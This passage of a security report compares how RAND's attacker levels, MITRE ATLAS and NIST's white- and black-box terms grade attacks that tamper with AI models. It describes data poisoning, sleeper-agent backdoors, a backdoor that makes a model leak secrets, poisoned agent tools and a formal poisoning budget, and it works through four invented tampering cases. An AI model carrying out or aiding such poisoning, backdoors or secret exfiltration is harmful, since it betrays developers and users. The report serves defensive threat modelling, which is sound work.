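RAND's analysis of recruitment is also useful, but its scores need more caution because they include attackers' willingness to accept the costs and risks in order to steal weights. Criminals might pay a large bribe for a frontier model's weights but, if Banerjee and Aarne are right about their motives, not for an altered model. But a bribed employee who only has to change some data doesn't need to carry anything out of the building. The true score for tampering could be higher or lower than RAND's, and nobody has asked a comparable panel to estimate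 it.

The definitions don't mention machine-learning skill. From OC1 to OC3, they specify only expertise in information security. A graduate student who can fine-tune a model but has never broken into a network would rank at OC1 or below. Ten experienced hackers would rank at OC3 even if none of them knew how to prepare training data. RAND's example of an insider, a senior member of the research team, would have machine-learning skill, but the definition mentions only the insider's access. The gap probably matters less at OC4 and OC5, whose teams draw on a variety of "relevant professions" that could include machine learning. An OC3 group could also hire a specialist with some of its million dollars, if it could find one who was willing.

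The OC levels are least suited to attacks that need no break-in. Poisoning part of the LAION-400M image dataset would cost $60, or 6% of an OC1 budget. Publishers of altered open-weight models and fine-tuning customers don't have to break in either. In all three cases, the result depends on things the OC definitions leave out, such as whether the poison passes the filters and whether anyone uses the altered model. An OC1 label would correctly describe the attacker's means but would be a poor guide to the chance of success.

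### The 2026 extension

RAND has since applied the same scale to protecting the techniques and know-how that make developers' AI models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged and proposes five matching "insight security levels". It again focuses on confidentiality and covers integrity only where it affects whether secrets stay secret.

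Such secrets are harder to contain than weights because some are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before and describe six as new. Most of the six involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher out at a conference. The 20 experts they consulted, half at a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and half remotely, repeatedly said that human intelligence gathering was the threat to prioritize.

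One of the new vectors is data poisoning that gives the model a backdoor, which makes it copy secrets to a less secure place or hide them in its output. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the attack very sophisticated and report that security staff at frontier AI companies are worried about it. As evidence that the mechanism works, they cite the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which changing the year in the prompt led a model to insert vulnerabilities into code. This brings tampering into RAND's framework for the first time, but only as a means of theft, so the framework would still not cover a model poisoned to write insecure code for customers.

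The two studies appear to differ on software supply chains. In the 2024 study, both supply chain rows in the table above scored 1 for amateurs (OC1) and 2 for OC2. In the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that attacks through software suppliers, including the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components, "scored highly across all capability levels". They attribute this to the low barrier to exploiting the open-source software that most AI development depends on. Corrupting hardware remained much harder for OC1 and OC2.

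Part of the difference may come from the target. A researcher's laptop is unlikely to hold a frontier model's weights but may well hold a valuable technique, so a malicious package that infects the laptop is more likely to count as a success in the second study. The second study also had fewer experts, who answered at a later date.

The difference in scoring may matter more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their method as an adaptation of the 2024 one, but their experts rated each vector as feasible or not, and the team combined these ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. If a higher score means that more experts answered yes, it measures agreement that an attack is possible, whereas the 2024 scores estimate how often it would succeed. An attack that works one time in ten would score 1 on the 2024 scale, but if nine out of ten experts considered it feasible, it could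 score close to 5 on the 2026 scale. The 2026 report doesn't print its table of scores, so readers can't tell how far apart the results are.

The disagreement matters for tampering because it affects how capable an attacker must be to get inside a developer's systems. In December 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a malicious package that stole sensitive data from the computers it infected. A package that can steal files may also be able to change them, depending on its permissions. If the 2026 experts are right, amateurs could sometimes gain this kind of access, although access is only one of the five requirements.

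## What does MITRE ATLAS record about attackers?

MITRE ATLAS records what attackers do to AI systems. Unlike RAND's scores, it covers tampering directly, with separate entries for poisoning a dataset, altering a model and publishing the result for others to download. The entries don't specify how many people, how much skill or how much money each action takes, so a reader can use ATLAS to work out the steps of an attack but not who could complete them.

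### How the catalogue works

ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how hackers attack ordinary computer networks. In both, a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and MITRE divides some techniques into sub-techniques. Each has an identifier, such as AML.T0020 for Poison Training Data, and a sub-technique's identifier has an extra number after a second dot.

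Mitigations are defences against particular techniques. Each case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. ATLAS draws on real attacks and realistic demonstrations, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory. Many of the demonstrations come from red teams, which attack a system to test it.

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), also has 16 tactics, 14 of them with counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access is gaining some way to study a model or feed data to it, and AI Attack Staging is preparing an attack on a model, for instance by poisoning it.

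Some of the shared tactics work differently when the target is a model. In an ordinary network, "persistence" means keeping access after the victim restarts a machine or changes a password. MITRE also counts poisoned training data and manipulated models as ways to persist. A model already trained on an intruder's data stays altered even after the company discovers the intruder and changes every password.

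The catalogue has grown quickly from the 30 techniques it had at its launch. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Version 5.1.0, released two months later, had 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI. The May 2026 release had 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). Attackers are unlikely to have invented 18 techniques in two months, so the growth probably reflects work by MITRE and its contributors more than any change in the threat.

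### The entries on tampering

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a maturity label, which grades the evidence that someone has used it:

- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- "Realized" means that a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

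The main tampering entries had these labels in version 5.1.0, from November 2025:

| Entry | Identifier | What the attacker does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Training Data | AML.T0020 | Changes a dataset or its labels to plant a weakness in models trained on it | Realized |
| Manipulate AI Model | AML.T0018 | Changes a model's behaviour or puts malicious code in it | Realized |
| Poison AI Model | AML.T0018.000 | Changes a model's weights, directly or by training | Demonstrated |
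| Modify AI Model Architecture | AML.T0018.001 | Adds or removes layers or processing steps | Demonstrated |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | AML.T0010 | Corrupts hardware, software, data or models that the victim relies on | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned Datasets | AML.T0019 | Puts a poisoned dataset in a public place | Demonstrated |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | AML.T0043.004 | Puts the trigger into a model's input | Demonstrated |

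Another entry, *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058), covers putting a poisoned model in a public registry or code repository. The model may be new or a changed copy of an existing open-source one.

MITRE's *Poison AI Model* is the entry closest to the whole idea of model tampering. Its definition includes editing the weights directly, training on poisoned data, further fine-tuning and any other interference with training, so it would cover both the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and emergent misalignment. It describes the results more narrowly, as changed behaviour on chosen topics, concepts or facts, or a general loss of performance. A secret loyalty that affects a model's behaviour across many subjects fits the methods in the definition, but not the results it lists.

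The "realized" labels on the broader entries don't establish that anyone has used a model with poisoned weights against a real victim. Manipulate AI Model is "realized", but the two sub-techniques in the table, which change how a model behaves, are only "demonstrated". The parent entry is probably "realized" because it also covers malware hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file. An attacker can do this without changing what the model has learned. AI Supply Chain Compromise has the same ambiguity. Version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* labels that entry's sub-techniques for data and for models "realized", but both include ordinary malware.

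ATLAS also lists Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) as "realized". The attacker feeds the finished model misleading inputs until people lose confidence in it. This doesn't change the weights, so it isn't tampering, despite the technique's name.

One identifier can also cover very different attacks. Poison Training Data would include both Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor and Hu and colleagues' attack on agents, which used far more documents. It would also include a stranger's edits to a web page and an employee's changes to a private dataset. MITRE notes that poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain or after a break-in, but it gives both the same identifier.

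### The 2026 additions

Much of MITRE's recent work concerns AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with outside companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. That phase of the project ended with the April 2026 updates. MITRE also moved to monthly releases and added a website filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity.

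One of the new entries, MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104), covers attackers who publish an agent tool containing a prompt injection. Tools are add-ons that let an agent do things such as search a database or send email, and a prompt injection is text written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A copy of the catalogue's data, insidejob's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, labels the technique "realized". MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0010.005), a related sub-technique of supply chain compromise, explains that these tools attract attackers because an agent often has broad permissions on its user's system, so a single bad tool can reach a great deal.

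Poisoned tools leave the model's weights and training data untouched, and removing the tool removes the cause, so they are not model tampering. But they do give attackers an alternative to it. Someone who wants an agent to leak passwords can publish a malicious tool without training anything, which adds to Banerjee and Aarne's doubts about whether criminals would bother to poison a model.

The companies that took part in the project may also have influenced its priorities. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 of them, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Lloyds. Most are banks, security firms and other businesses that use AI far more than they train it. They have more reason to worry about the AI agents they use than to catalogue what an insider at a frontier developer might do to post-training data.

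### From a published paper to a published model

ATLAS lists searching published research among the techniques attackers use. Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) has sub-techniques for journals, preprints and technical blogs, which an attacker can read to learn how a particular organisation uses AI. Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001), which is more relevant to published tampering methods, covers reading papers on how to attack a type of model and looking for existing code that carries out the attack.

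An attacker who finds existing attack code can use it, which MITRE lists as Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000). Otherwise, they can write their own, which MITRE lists as Adversarial AI Attacks (AML.T0017.000), with public research papers mentioned as a source of ideas. The catalogue thus separates published descriptions of attacks from published code. This distinction matters for uplift because an attacker who has only a description must still write the code.

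In November 2025, MITRE labelled taking existing code "realized" and writing an attack only "demonstrated". The entry for existing code covers much more than researchers' tampering code, so its label doesn't show that real attackers have used such code. MITRE's examples are general research libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox, best known for making inputs that fool a finished model. The entry also covers tools not designed for attacking AI.

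Someone who reads a paper and ends up releasing an altered model might pass through these entries:

1. Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis (AML.T0001)
2. Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001)
3. Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000) or Adversarial AI Attacks (AML.T0017.000)
4. Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000)
5. Verify Attack (AML.T0042)
6. Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058)
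7. AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003)

An attacker can carry out the first five entries before any contact with a victim. MITRE warns that defenders have trouble countering offline preparation, and here that includes training and testing the altered model. The model registry can first detect the attack at the sixth entry, and the victim can first detect it at the seventh.

The path also matches most of the five requirements. Downloading a model provides access, the third and fourth entries require machine-learning skill, and the last two cover delivery. For resources, the entry AI Development Workspaces (AML.T0008.000) covers renting specialised chips or using free services such as Google Colaboratory. The benefit comes under the Impact tactic, whose entries include Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000).

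But the list doesn't show how hard each step is. Uploading a model may take a few minutes, but strangers may never choose it over the original. The same seven entries would describe both a student's failed attempt and an intelligence service's successful one.

The path is more useful as a checklist for finding which steps would stop a particular attacker. For instance, a contractor who supplies training data usually can't complete Verify Attack on the real target. The best substitute in the catalogue is Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005), in which the attacker tests the attack on a similar model and hopes it will also work on the target.

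### What a maturity label can show

The three labels reflect the evidence MITRE has for each technique, not how difficult the technique is. An attack labeled "realized" is therefore not necessarily easier than one labeled "feasible". In the July 2026 release, the sub-technique for searching journals and conference papers has the lowest label, "feasible", although anyone with access to a library can do it. The sub-technique for searching preprints, which are even easier to get, is labeled "demonstrated" because MITRE has different evidence for it.

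One attacker is also enough for a technique to be labeled "Realized." Poison Training Data would get the label whether an intelligence service spent a year and several million dollars poisoning a dataset or a teenager did it over a weekend. Readers have to check the case studies to find out which happened, and even a detailed account of an attack may leave out its budget.

The definitions concern what has happened, so they give no reason to downgrade a technique's label when the technique stops working. A technique that succeeded once against a poorly defended system could stay "realized" after every major developer had learned to block it.

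Still, the labels carry some information about attackers. A "realized" label means that somebody outside a laboratory had the means and the motive to try the technique. For a "demonstrated" technique, the means exist but the motive is unproven, because red teams are paid to test attacks whether or not criminals would find them worthwhile. This is a limitation for tampering, since the hardest requirement for several kinds of attacker is finding a way to benefit.

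### Does ATLAS look backward?

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) objects that ATT&CK and ATLAS are organised around observed behaviour and built after the fact. Zhang is concerned with developers who are about to release an open-weight model. They can't recall the weights after release, so they need to describe possible attackers in advance, by attributes such as skill and money, and a list of what earlier attackers did is a poor substitute for that.

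ATLAS is only partly backward-looking, because it can include an attack that has worked in a laboratory but that no criminal has tried. Version 5.1.0, for example, listed tampering with the hardware supply chain as only "feasible". Someone must still have shown that a technique works, so new kinds of attack enter the catalogue after a delay. Monthly releases should shorten that delay, but MITRE can't catalogue a method that nobody has thought of or that its inventor has kept secret.

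Such a delay can hide how dangerous an attacker is, as a study of ATT&CK shows. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking with its AI model, Claude. They matched the users' activity to ATT&CK and gave each user a risk score out of 100. The highest-scoring attacker had used an AI agent to run many stages of a spying campaign autonomously, but ATT&CK had no entry for that kind of autonomous control. The campaign looked unremarkable when judged by ATT&CK's entries alone. It involved 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users had each tried about as many, and several low-risk users had tried more.

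A fairer complaint is that ATLAS describes attackers' actions but not the attackers themselves. MITRE's published counts for ATLAS cover tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, but not attackers. This omission is a choice, since ATT&CK does record them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version of ATT&CK had 182 groups and 61 campaigns. ATLAS could add similar records once enough identifiable groups have attacked AI systems.

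Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques a user tried was a weak guide to the user's risk score. The correlation was 0.27, which means the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The particular technique mattered more. The 54 users who had Claude help them move between machines inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

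Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, no better than the number of techniques. This is also a difficulty for Zhang, since a profile of an attacker would include skill. The study is a limited test of either approach. Anthropic designed the score to show how much concern a case deserves, not to forecast whether an attack will succeed. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and they were using AI to attack other systems rather than tampering with models.

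Defenders of MITRE's approach can reply that observed behaviour is firmer evidence than estimated capability. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", and readers can check a documented attack in a way they can't check an expert's guess. For instance, RAND's two panels seem to have disagreed about whether amateurs could corrupt a supplier's software, and one well-documented case of an amateur doing so would be stronger evidence than either panel's score.

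The reply works well only for attacks that appear in the record. Ransomware victims learn of the attack because the criminal has to ask for money, whereas a backdoor is valuable only while it stays undiscovered. The most successful tampering attacks are therefore the least likely to become case studies, and a "demonstrated" label on Poison AI Model is weak evidence that no one has used it in a real attack.

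Developers need estimates of attacker capability, despite their flaws, because they are the only guide to attacks that haven't yet been discovered. MITRE could make these estimates easier to test by recording, in any case study of a poisoned model, how many people worked on the attack, for how long and with what access. Others could then compare the case with RAND's definitions and see whether the attacker needed as much as the experts supposed.

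## What do "white-box" and "black-box" say about a tamperer?

"White-box" and "black-box" describe how much an attacker knows about a model, from everything to little or nothing. Neither term indicates whether the attacker can change the model, as a tamperer must. The terms work better for the attacks that made them popular, in which the attacker changes only the model's inputs.

### Fooling a finished model

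In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have made image classifiers misread road signs by putting stickers on the signs. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, teams led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks.

The method relies on gradients of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The loss is written L(w, x, y), where w is the weights, x the input and y the right answer. A gradient shows how the loss would change if some of these numbers moved slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to w and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An evasion attacker leaves w alone, computes the gradient with respect to x, and adjusts the input to increase the loss. In a photograph, the changes can be too small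 for a person to notice.

An attacker needs the weights to compute this gradient exactly, so this is a white-box attack. Attackers without the weights can send the model many slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from its confidence scores. They can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

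Real attackers may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had made simple edits to the images without calculating anything.

### Three levels of knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues define the levels as follows:

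- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings that the developer chooses before training).
- A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.
- A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none. This attacker may be able to send queries but doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

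Researchers use the white-box assumption to test defences against the worst case, since a defence that stops an attacker who knows everything should also stop one who knows less. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

"Grey-box" covers so many situations that Suciu and colleagues divided it further. *WAPP* (2026), a study of firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, lists the four parts of their framework as features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three cover what an attacker may know, namely which features of the data a model uses, how it learns and which examples it learned from. Leverage is about which features the attacker can change.

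"White-box" has more than one meaning. The general definition above includes access to the training data, but when Vassilev and colleagues discuss evasion, they require only the architecture and weights. *SoK* (2026), a review of prompts that get models to break their safety rules, also uses the narrower meaning. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model whose training data is private is therefore white-box in the narrower sense but grey-box under the general definition.

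### What an attacker can control

Vassilev and colleagues list attackers' capabilities separately from their knowledge. They give six for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and four for generative AI, such as chatbots. Three appear on both lists, which leaves seven different ones:

| Capability | Meaning | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Can it change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or changing some of the training examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
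| Model control | Changing the model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code control | Changing the code of the learning algorithm, including outside libraries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Label limit | Being unable to choose the labels on poisoned examples | Yes | No | No, it is a restriction |
| Testing data control | Changing the inputs to a finished model | Yes | No | No |
| Query access | Sending requests and seeing the answers | Yes | Yes | No |
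| Resource control | Changing documents or web pages that the model reads while in use | No | Yes | No |

The label limit describes a common situation. For example, someone who wants to poison a malware detector can submit files to a service that collects samples, but antivirus software labels each one as malicious or benign. Attacks under this restriction usually need more poisoned examples.

The list for generative AI leaves out source code control, so the closest entry for an employee who alters a language model's training code is "model control."

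### Reading a model and changing it

The difference between permission to read a file and permission to change it also applies to models:

| | Cannot change the model that victims use | Can change the model that victims use |
|---|---|---|
| Knows little about it | A customer who only sends prompts | A stranger whose planted text gets into the training data |
| Knows a lot about it | A thief who has copied the weights | An employee who runs the training |

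The knowledge scale distinguishes the rows of this table, while tampering depends on the columns. The thief has read access without write access.

An attacker can also have write access without read access. Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning services as a form of model control, although a customer of such a service may never see the weights. In one threat model from *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), which studies how to extract private training data, the attacker interferes directly with training but can't access the finished weights and can only query the model once it is in use. In another, the attacker contributes a few training examples and never sees the training process or the weights.

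*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the weights at every training step. The paper states the attacker's power to replace training examples as a separate assumption, so a reader can see which part of the threat comes from knowledge and which from control.

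Other papers blur the distinction between what an attacker knows and what it controls. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "white-box" for a malicious company that builds the model and "black-box" for an outsider who poisons a small share of the data, typically 5% or less. The company does know more, but the experiments depend on its control. It can poison the entire training set, and it doesn't have to hide the poisoning from a separate model builder.

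*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) claims that attackers often need grey-box or white-box access to plant a persistent backdoor. This is reasonable if "access" means permission to edit the weights or the training data, but misleading if it means knowledge of the model, because the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments required only poisoned documents.

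### The poisoning threat model in symbols

Researchers who study backdoors use fairly similar formal descriptions of the attacker. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give one for image classifiers. A simplified version needs these symbols:

- D is the clean training set. It contains n examples, each of which pairs an input x with the right answer y.
- P is the set of poisoned examples that the attacker adds, and |P| is the number of examples in it.
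- ε (epsilon) is the attacker's budget, as a fraction of n.
- f is the model that the developer would get by training on D alone, and g is the model that results from training on D and P together.
- τ (tau) is a function that puts the trigger into an input, so τ(x) is the input x with the trigger added.
- t is the output that the attacker wants.

The attacker has to keep within the budget:

|P| ≤ εn

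The attack then succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- Imperceptibility: g performs about as well as f on ordinary inputs.
- Effectiveness: g(τ(x)) = t for most inputs x.

Khaddaj and colleagues give 1% as a typical budget. With a million clean examples (n = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01), the attacker may add up to 10,000 poisoned ones. In their own version, the attacker replaces examples instead of adding them, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) similarly defines ε as the poisoned fraction of the dataset. The difference is tiny for small budgets, since adding 10,000 examples to a million makes the final dataset 0.99% poisoned instead of 1%.

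For a classifier, effectiveness is easy to measure as the share of triggered test inputs that produce t. A language model can produce the intended behaviour in many wordings, so researchers need another measure. Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful gibberish attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200. For the backdoor that switched languages, they also checked whether phrases resembling the trigger set it off, which tests imperceptibility on the inputs where it is most likely to fail.

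The definition doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the model, though Khaddaj and colleagues let the attacker see the clean training set before choosing the poison, which a stranger on the web usually can't do. The definition also leaves out attackers who control the training procedure or edit a finished model. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) assigns those attackers to more complex threat models. Finally, the definition assumes a trigger τ, which emergent misalignment doesn't need and a broad, always-active secret loyalty doesn't have. A model that behaves badly on ordinary questions also fails the imperceptibility condition.

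A model can meet the effectiveness condition even when nobody has poisoned it. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary image classifier label the picture "tennis ball", whatever else it showed. They argue that without further assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender can't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature of the data. An investigator who finds a trigger in a finished model therefore still has to show that somebody put it there.

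### A fraction or a count

The budget εn grows with the dataset. The alternative is a fixed count, |P| ≤ m, that doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

The fraction comes from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from data when an adversary has chosen a share ε of it. Counts have been used since at least 2017, when *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, an early paper on backdoors, described the attacker by the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' finding of a near-constant count is a good reason to use counts for simple backdoors. The evidence on agents is less clear because Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poisoned data within a dataset of fixed size, so the count and the fraction fell together.

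The choice between a count and a fraction also depends on what limits the attacker. A person who posts comments on websites can write only a limited number, however large the dataset is, so a count fits better. A contractor who supplies a tenth of a company's fine-tuning data will supply more as the company buys more, so a fraction fits better.

### Where the knowledge scale fails

Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the web only as an ordinary reader or author, with no access to the developer's training code, infrastructure, data or weights. They describe this attacker's influence as "indirect and probabilistic". The attacker ranks at or near the bottom of the knowledge scale, but can still change the model for everyone who uses it if enough planted text gets through the filters and its effect survives post-training. The attacker can also plant the text before training starts,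 when the model's weights don't yet exist.

Knowledge can still help a poisoner. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods for calculating which poisoned examples would do the most damage. These methods may require white-box access to the model and its data, but a grey-box attacker can run the calculation on a substitute model instead. Simply mislabeling examples requires no such knowledge, but ruining a model's overall performance this way may require poisoning a large share of the data.

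The scale has a different problem with open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so a student, a crime group and an intelligence service are all white-box attackers, at least in the narrower sense. The label reflects the developer's decision to publish and doesn't distinguish between them. If the developer had kept the weights private, all three would start as black-box attackers, and the intelligence service would probably have the best chance of gaining white-box access by stealing the weights.

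The white-box label doesn't mean that a tamperer can harm other users, because the tamperer still has to get someone to use the altered model.

### Black-box attackers and black-box audits

The "black-box" in "black-box audit" describes what the inspector can see. *SoK* applies both terms to defenders as well as attackers. A black-box defender can access only the model's inputs and outputs, and can filter either. A white-box defender can also retrain the model or monitor what happens inside it.

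The two uses are easy to confuse in research on tampering. Black-box audits missed the narrow secret loyalties described by Kwon and colleagues, but the researchers who trained those loyalties into the models had full access to the weights. Conversely, a stranger who knows nothing about a model can poison its data, and the developer can inspect the result with full access. A claim that a backdoor is "undetectable in the black-box setting" therefore describes the inspector's access and doesn't indicate how capable the backdoor's maker was.

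### Adding position, time and influence

Vassilev and colleagues published their guide in March 2025, and NIST has said it plans to update the guide annually. Several papers from 2026 propose describing attackers by more than what they know.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) keeps the knowledge scale but adds the attacker's position, goal and persistence. The position can be external, semi-trusted (such as a malicious user with a legitimate account) or in the supply chain. Position distinguishes attackers who may both be black-box, such as an external stranger who poisons web pages and a semi-trusted customer who types hostile prompts. An employee who tampers with training fits none of the three positions well, although Chu's separate list of actors includes developers and links them to poisoning during training.

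Chu's persistence category is harder to apply to tampering. It distinguishes a single interaction from a sustained campaign, so it describes how long the attacker keeps working. Chu classes sleeper agents as persistent, but the part that lasts is the change to the model. A poisoner could post text once and still leave a backdoor that works for as long as people use the model.

Chu handles this better with a related idea, classifying attacks by the delay between planting something harmful and the harm itself. A backdoor in the weights is "dormant" because it may stay inactive for thousands of sessions or never appear during testing. Chu points out that an agent's memory records won't reveal it, because the attacker never wrote anything to the memory.

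Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, sort attackers mainly by what they can reach. Three of their seven types match common routes to tampering. One can influence the training data, another can supply fine-tuning data or adapters, and a third can alter model files or software on their way to the user. The seventh type, an insider, has privileged access to data stores and model versions, but the attacks they list for it are mostly data theft and changes to policies or logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that one attacker can belong to several types, and that "poisoning" is too vague unless a writer specifies what the attacker poisons.

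The formal model above assumes one attacker and one dataset. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead allows for separate attacks on each stage of post-training. One attacker may poison several stages with the same trigger, or different attackers may each poison one stage. This is closer to how companies build models, since different people may write the example answers and rate the model's replies.

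Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and they usually count gaining unauthorised access or control as success. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes that they should also look for an "adversarial influence path", a feasible series of actions by which an attacker affects the behaviour of an AI system. Poisoned training examples count, even if the attacker never breaks into anything. The idea is much broader than tampering because it also covers hostile prompts and misleading sensor readings.

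They guard against exaggerated claims by requiring the tester to state what access the attacker has and to show that the resulting behaviour defeats a purpose of the system, such as reporting serious security incidents to a human. By this standard, a backdoor in a model on a researcher's own computer doesn't count as a successful penetration, because it doesn't affect a system that people rely on.

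## How do the three frameworks grade the same four attacks?

The three frameworks often disagree about how strong an attacker is. A hobbyist with a downloaded model ranks at the bottom of RAND's scale, but under the categories of adversarial machine learning, the same hobbyist has nearly complete knowledge and control of the model. This section applies all three frameworks to the same four invented attacks to make the reasons for such disagreements easier to see.

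### The cases

The outsider is one person with no connection to any AI company. This person plants text on public web pages and hopes that a leading developer will collect it for pre-training.

The hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on home or rented hardware, and uploads the result to a public registry under a plausible name. It looks like one of the many improved versions that others share.

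The research engineer works on post-training at a leading company and has permission to edit the data. The engineer alters some of it, and the company trains its next model on the altered data.

The state service breaks into a developer's network and copies a stored model. It retrains the copy on its own computers, then replaces the original with the altered version before the developer releases the model.

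All four attackers want a backdoor with a fixed trigger, so any difference between their grades comes from the attackers and their access. The ATLAS column uses the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). The knowledge and control columns use the categories from the terminology guide by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025). An asterisk marks a placement that required judgement because the framework's text doesn't settle it.

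| Case | OC level | ATLAS entries | Knowledge | Control | Hardest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider plants text in public data | OC1* | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002)* | Black-box | Training data, a tiny part | Delivery* |
| Hobbyist uploads a retrained model | OC1* | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000); Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | White-box* | Model, but only the hobbyist's own copy | Delivery* |
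| Research engineer alters post-training data | OC3 | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020); Valid Accounts (AML.T0012)* | White-box* | Training data | Benefit* |
| State service replaces a stored model | OC4* | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012)*; Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000); AI Supply Chain Compromise: Container Registry (AML.T0010.004)* | Black-box at first, white-box after the theft* | Model | Access* |

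The engineer's OC level is the only one without an asterisk, because RAND's definition of OC3 expressly includes insiders with significant access.

The outsider's level is less certain. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reprint the definitions, OC1 includes experienced hackers when they carry out completely untargeted "spray and pray" attacks. Banerjee and Aarne happen to use the same phrase for poisoning pre-training data, because the attacker can't control which text survives. That favours OC1, but the budget would be tight. On Graf and colleagues' estimates, 250 poisoned documents would require posting 190,000 pages. An OC1 budget of $1,000 would allow about half a cent per page, and finishing in five days would mean posting a page roughly every two seconds, day and night. An OC2 operation would have about five cents per page and several weeks. A cautious rater could reasonably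 choose OC2.

The state service could be OC4 or OC5, but replacing one company's model might not be among a state's top priorities. RAND gives OC4 operations more than an 80% chance of success at several steps of a break-in, including using exposed passwords and finding an unknown software flaw. Those scores are for an average company, and a leading AI developer should be harder to attack.

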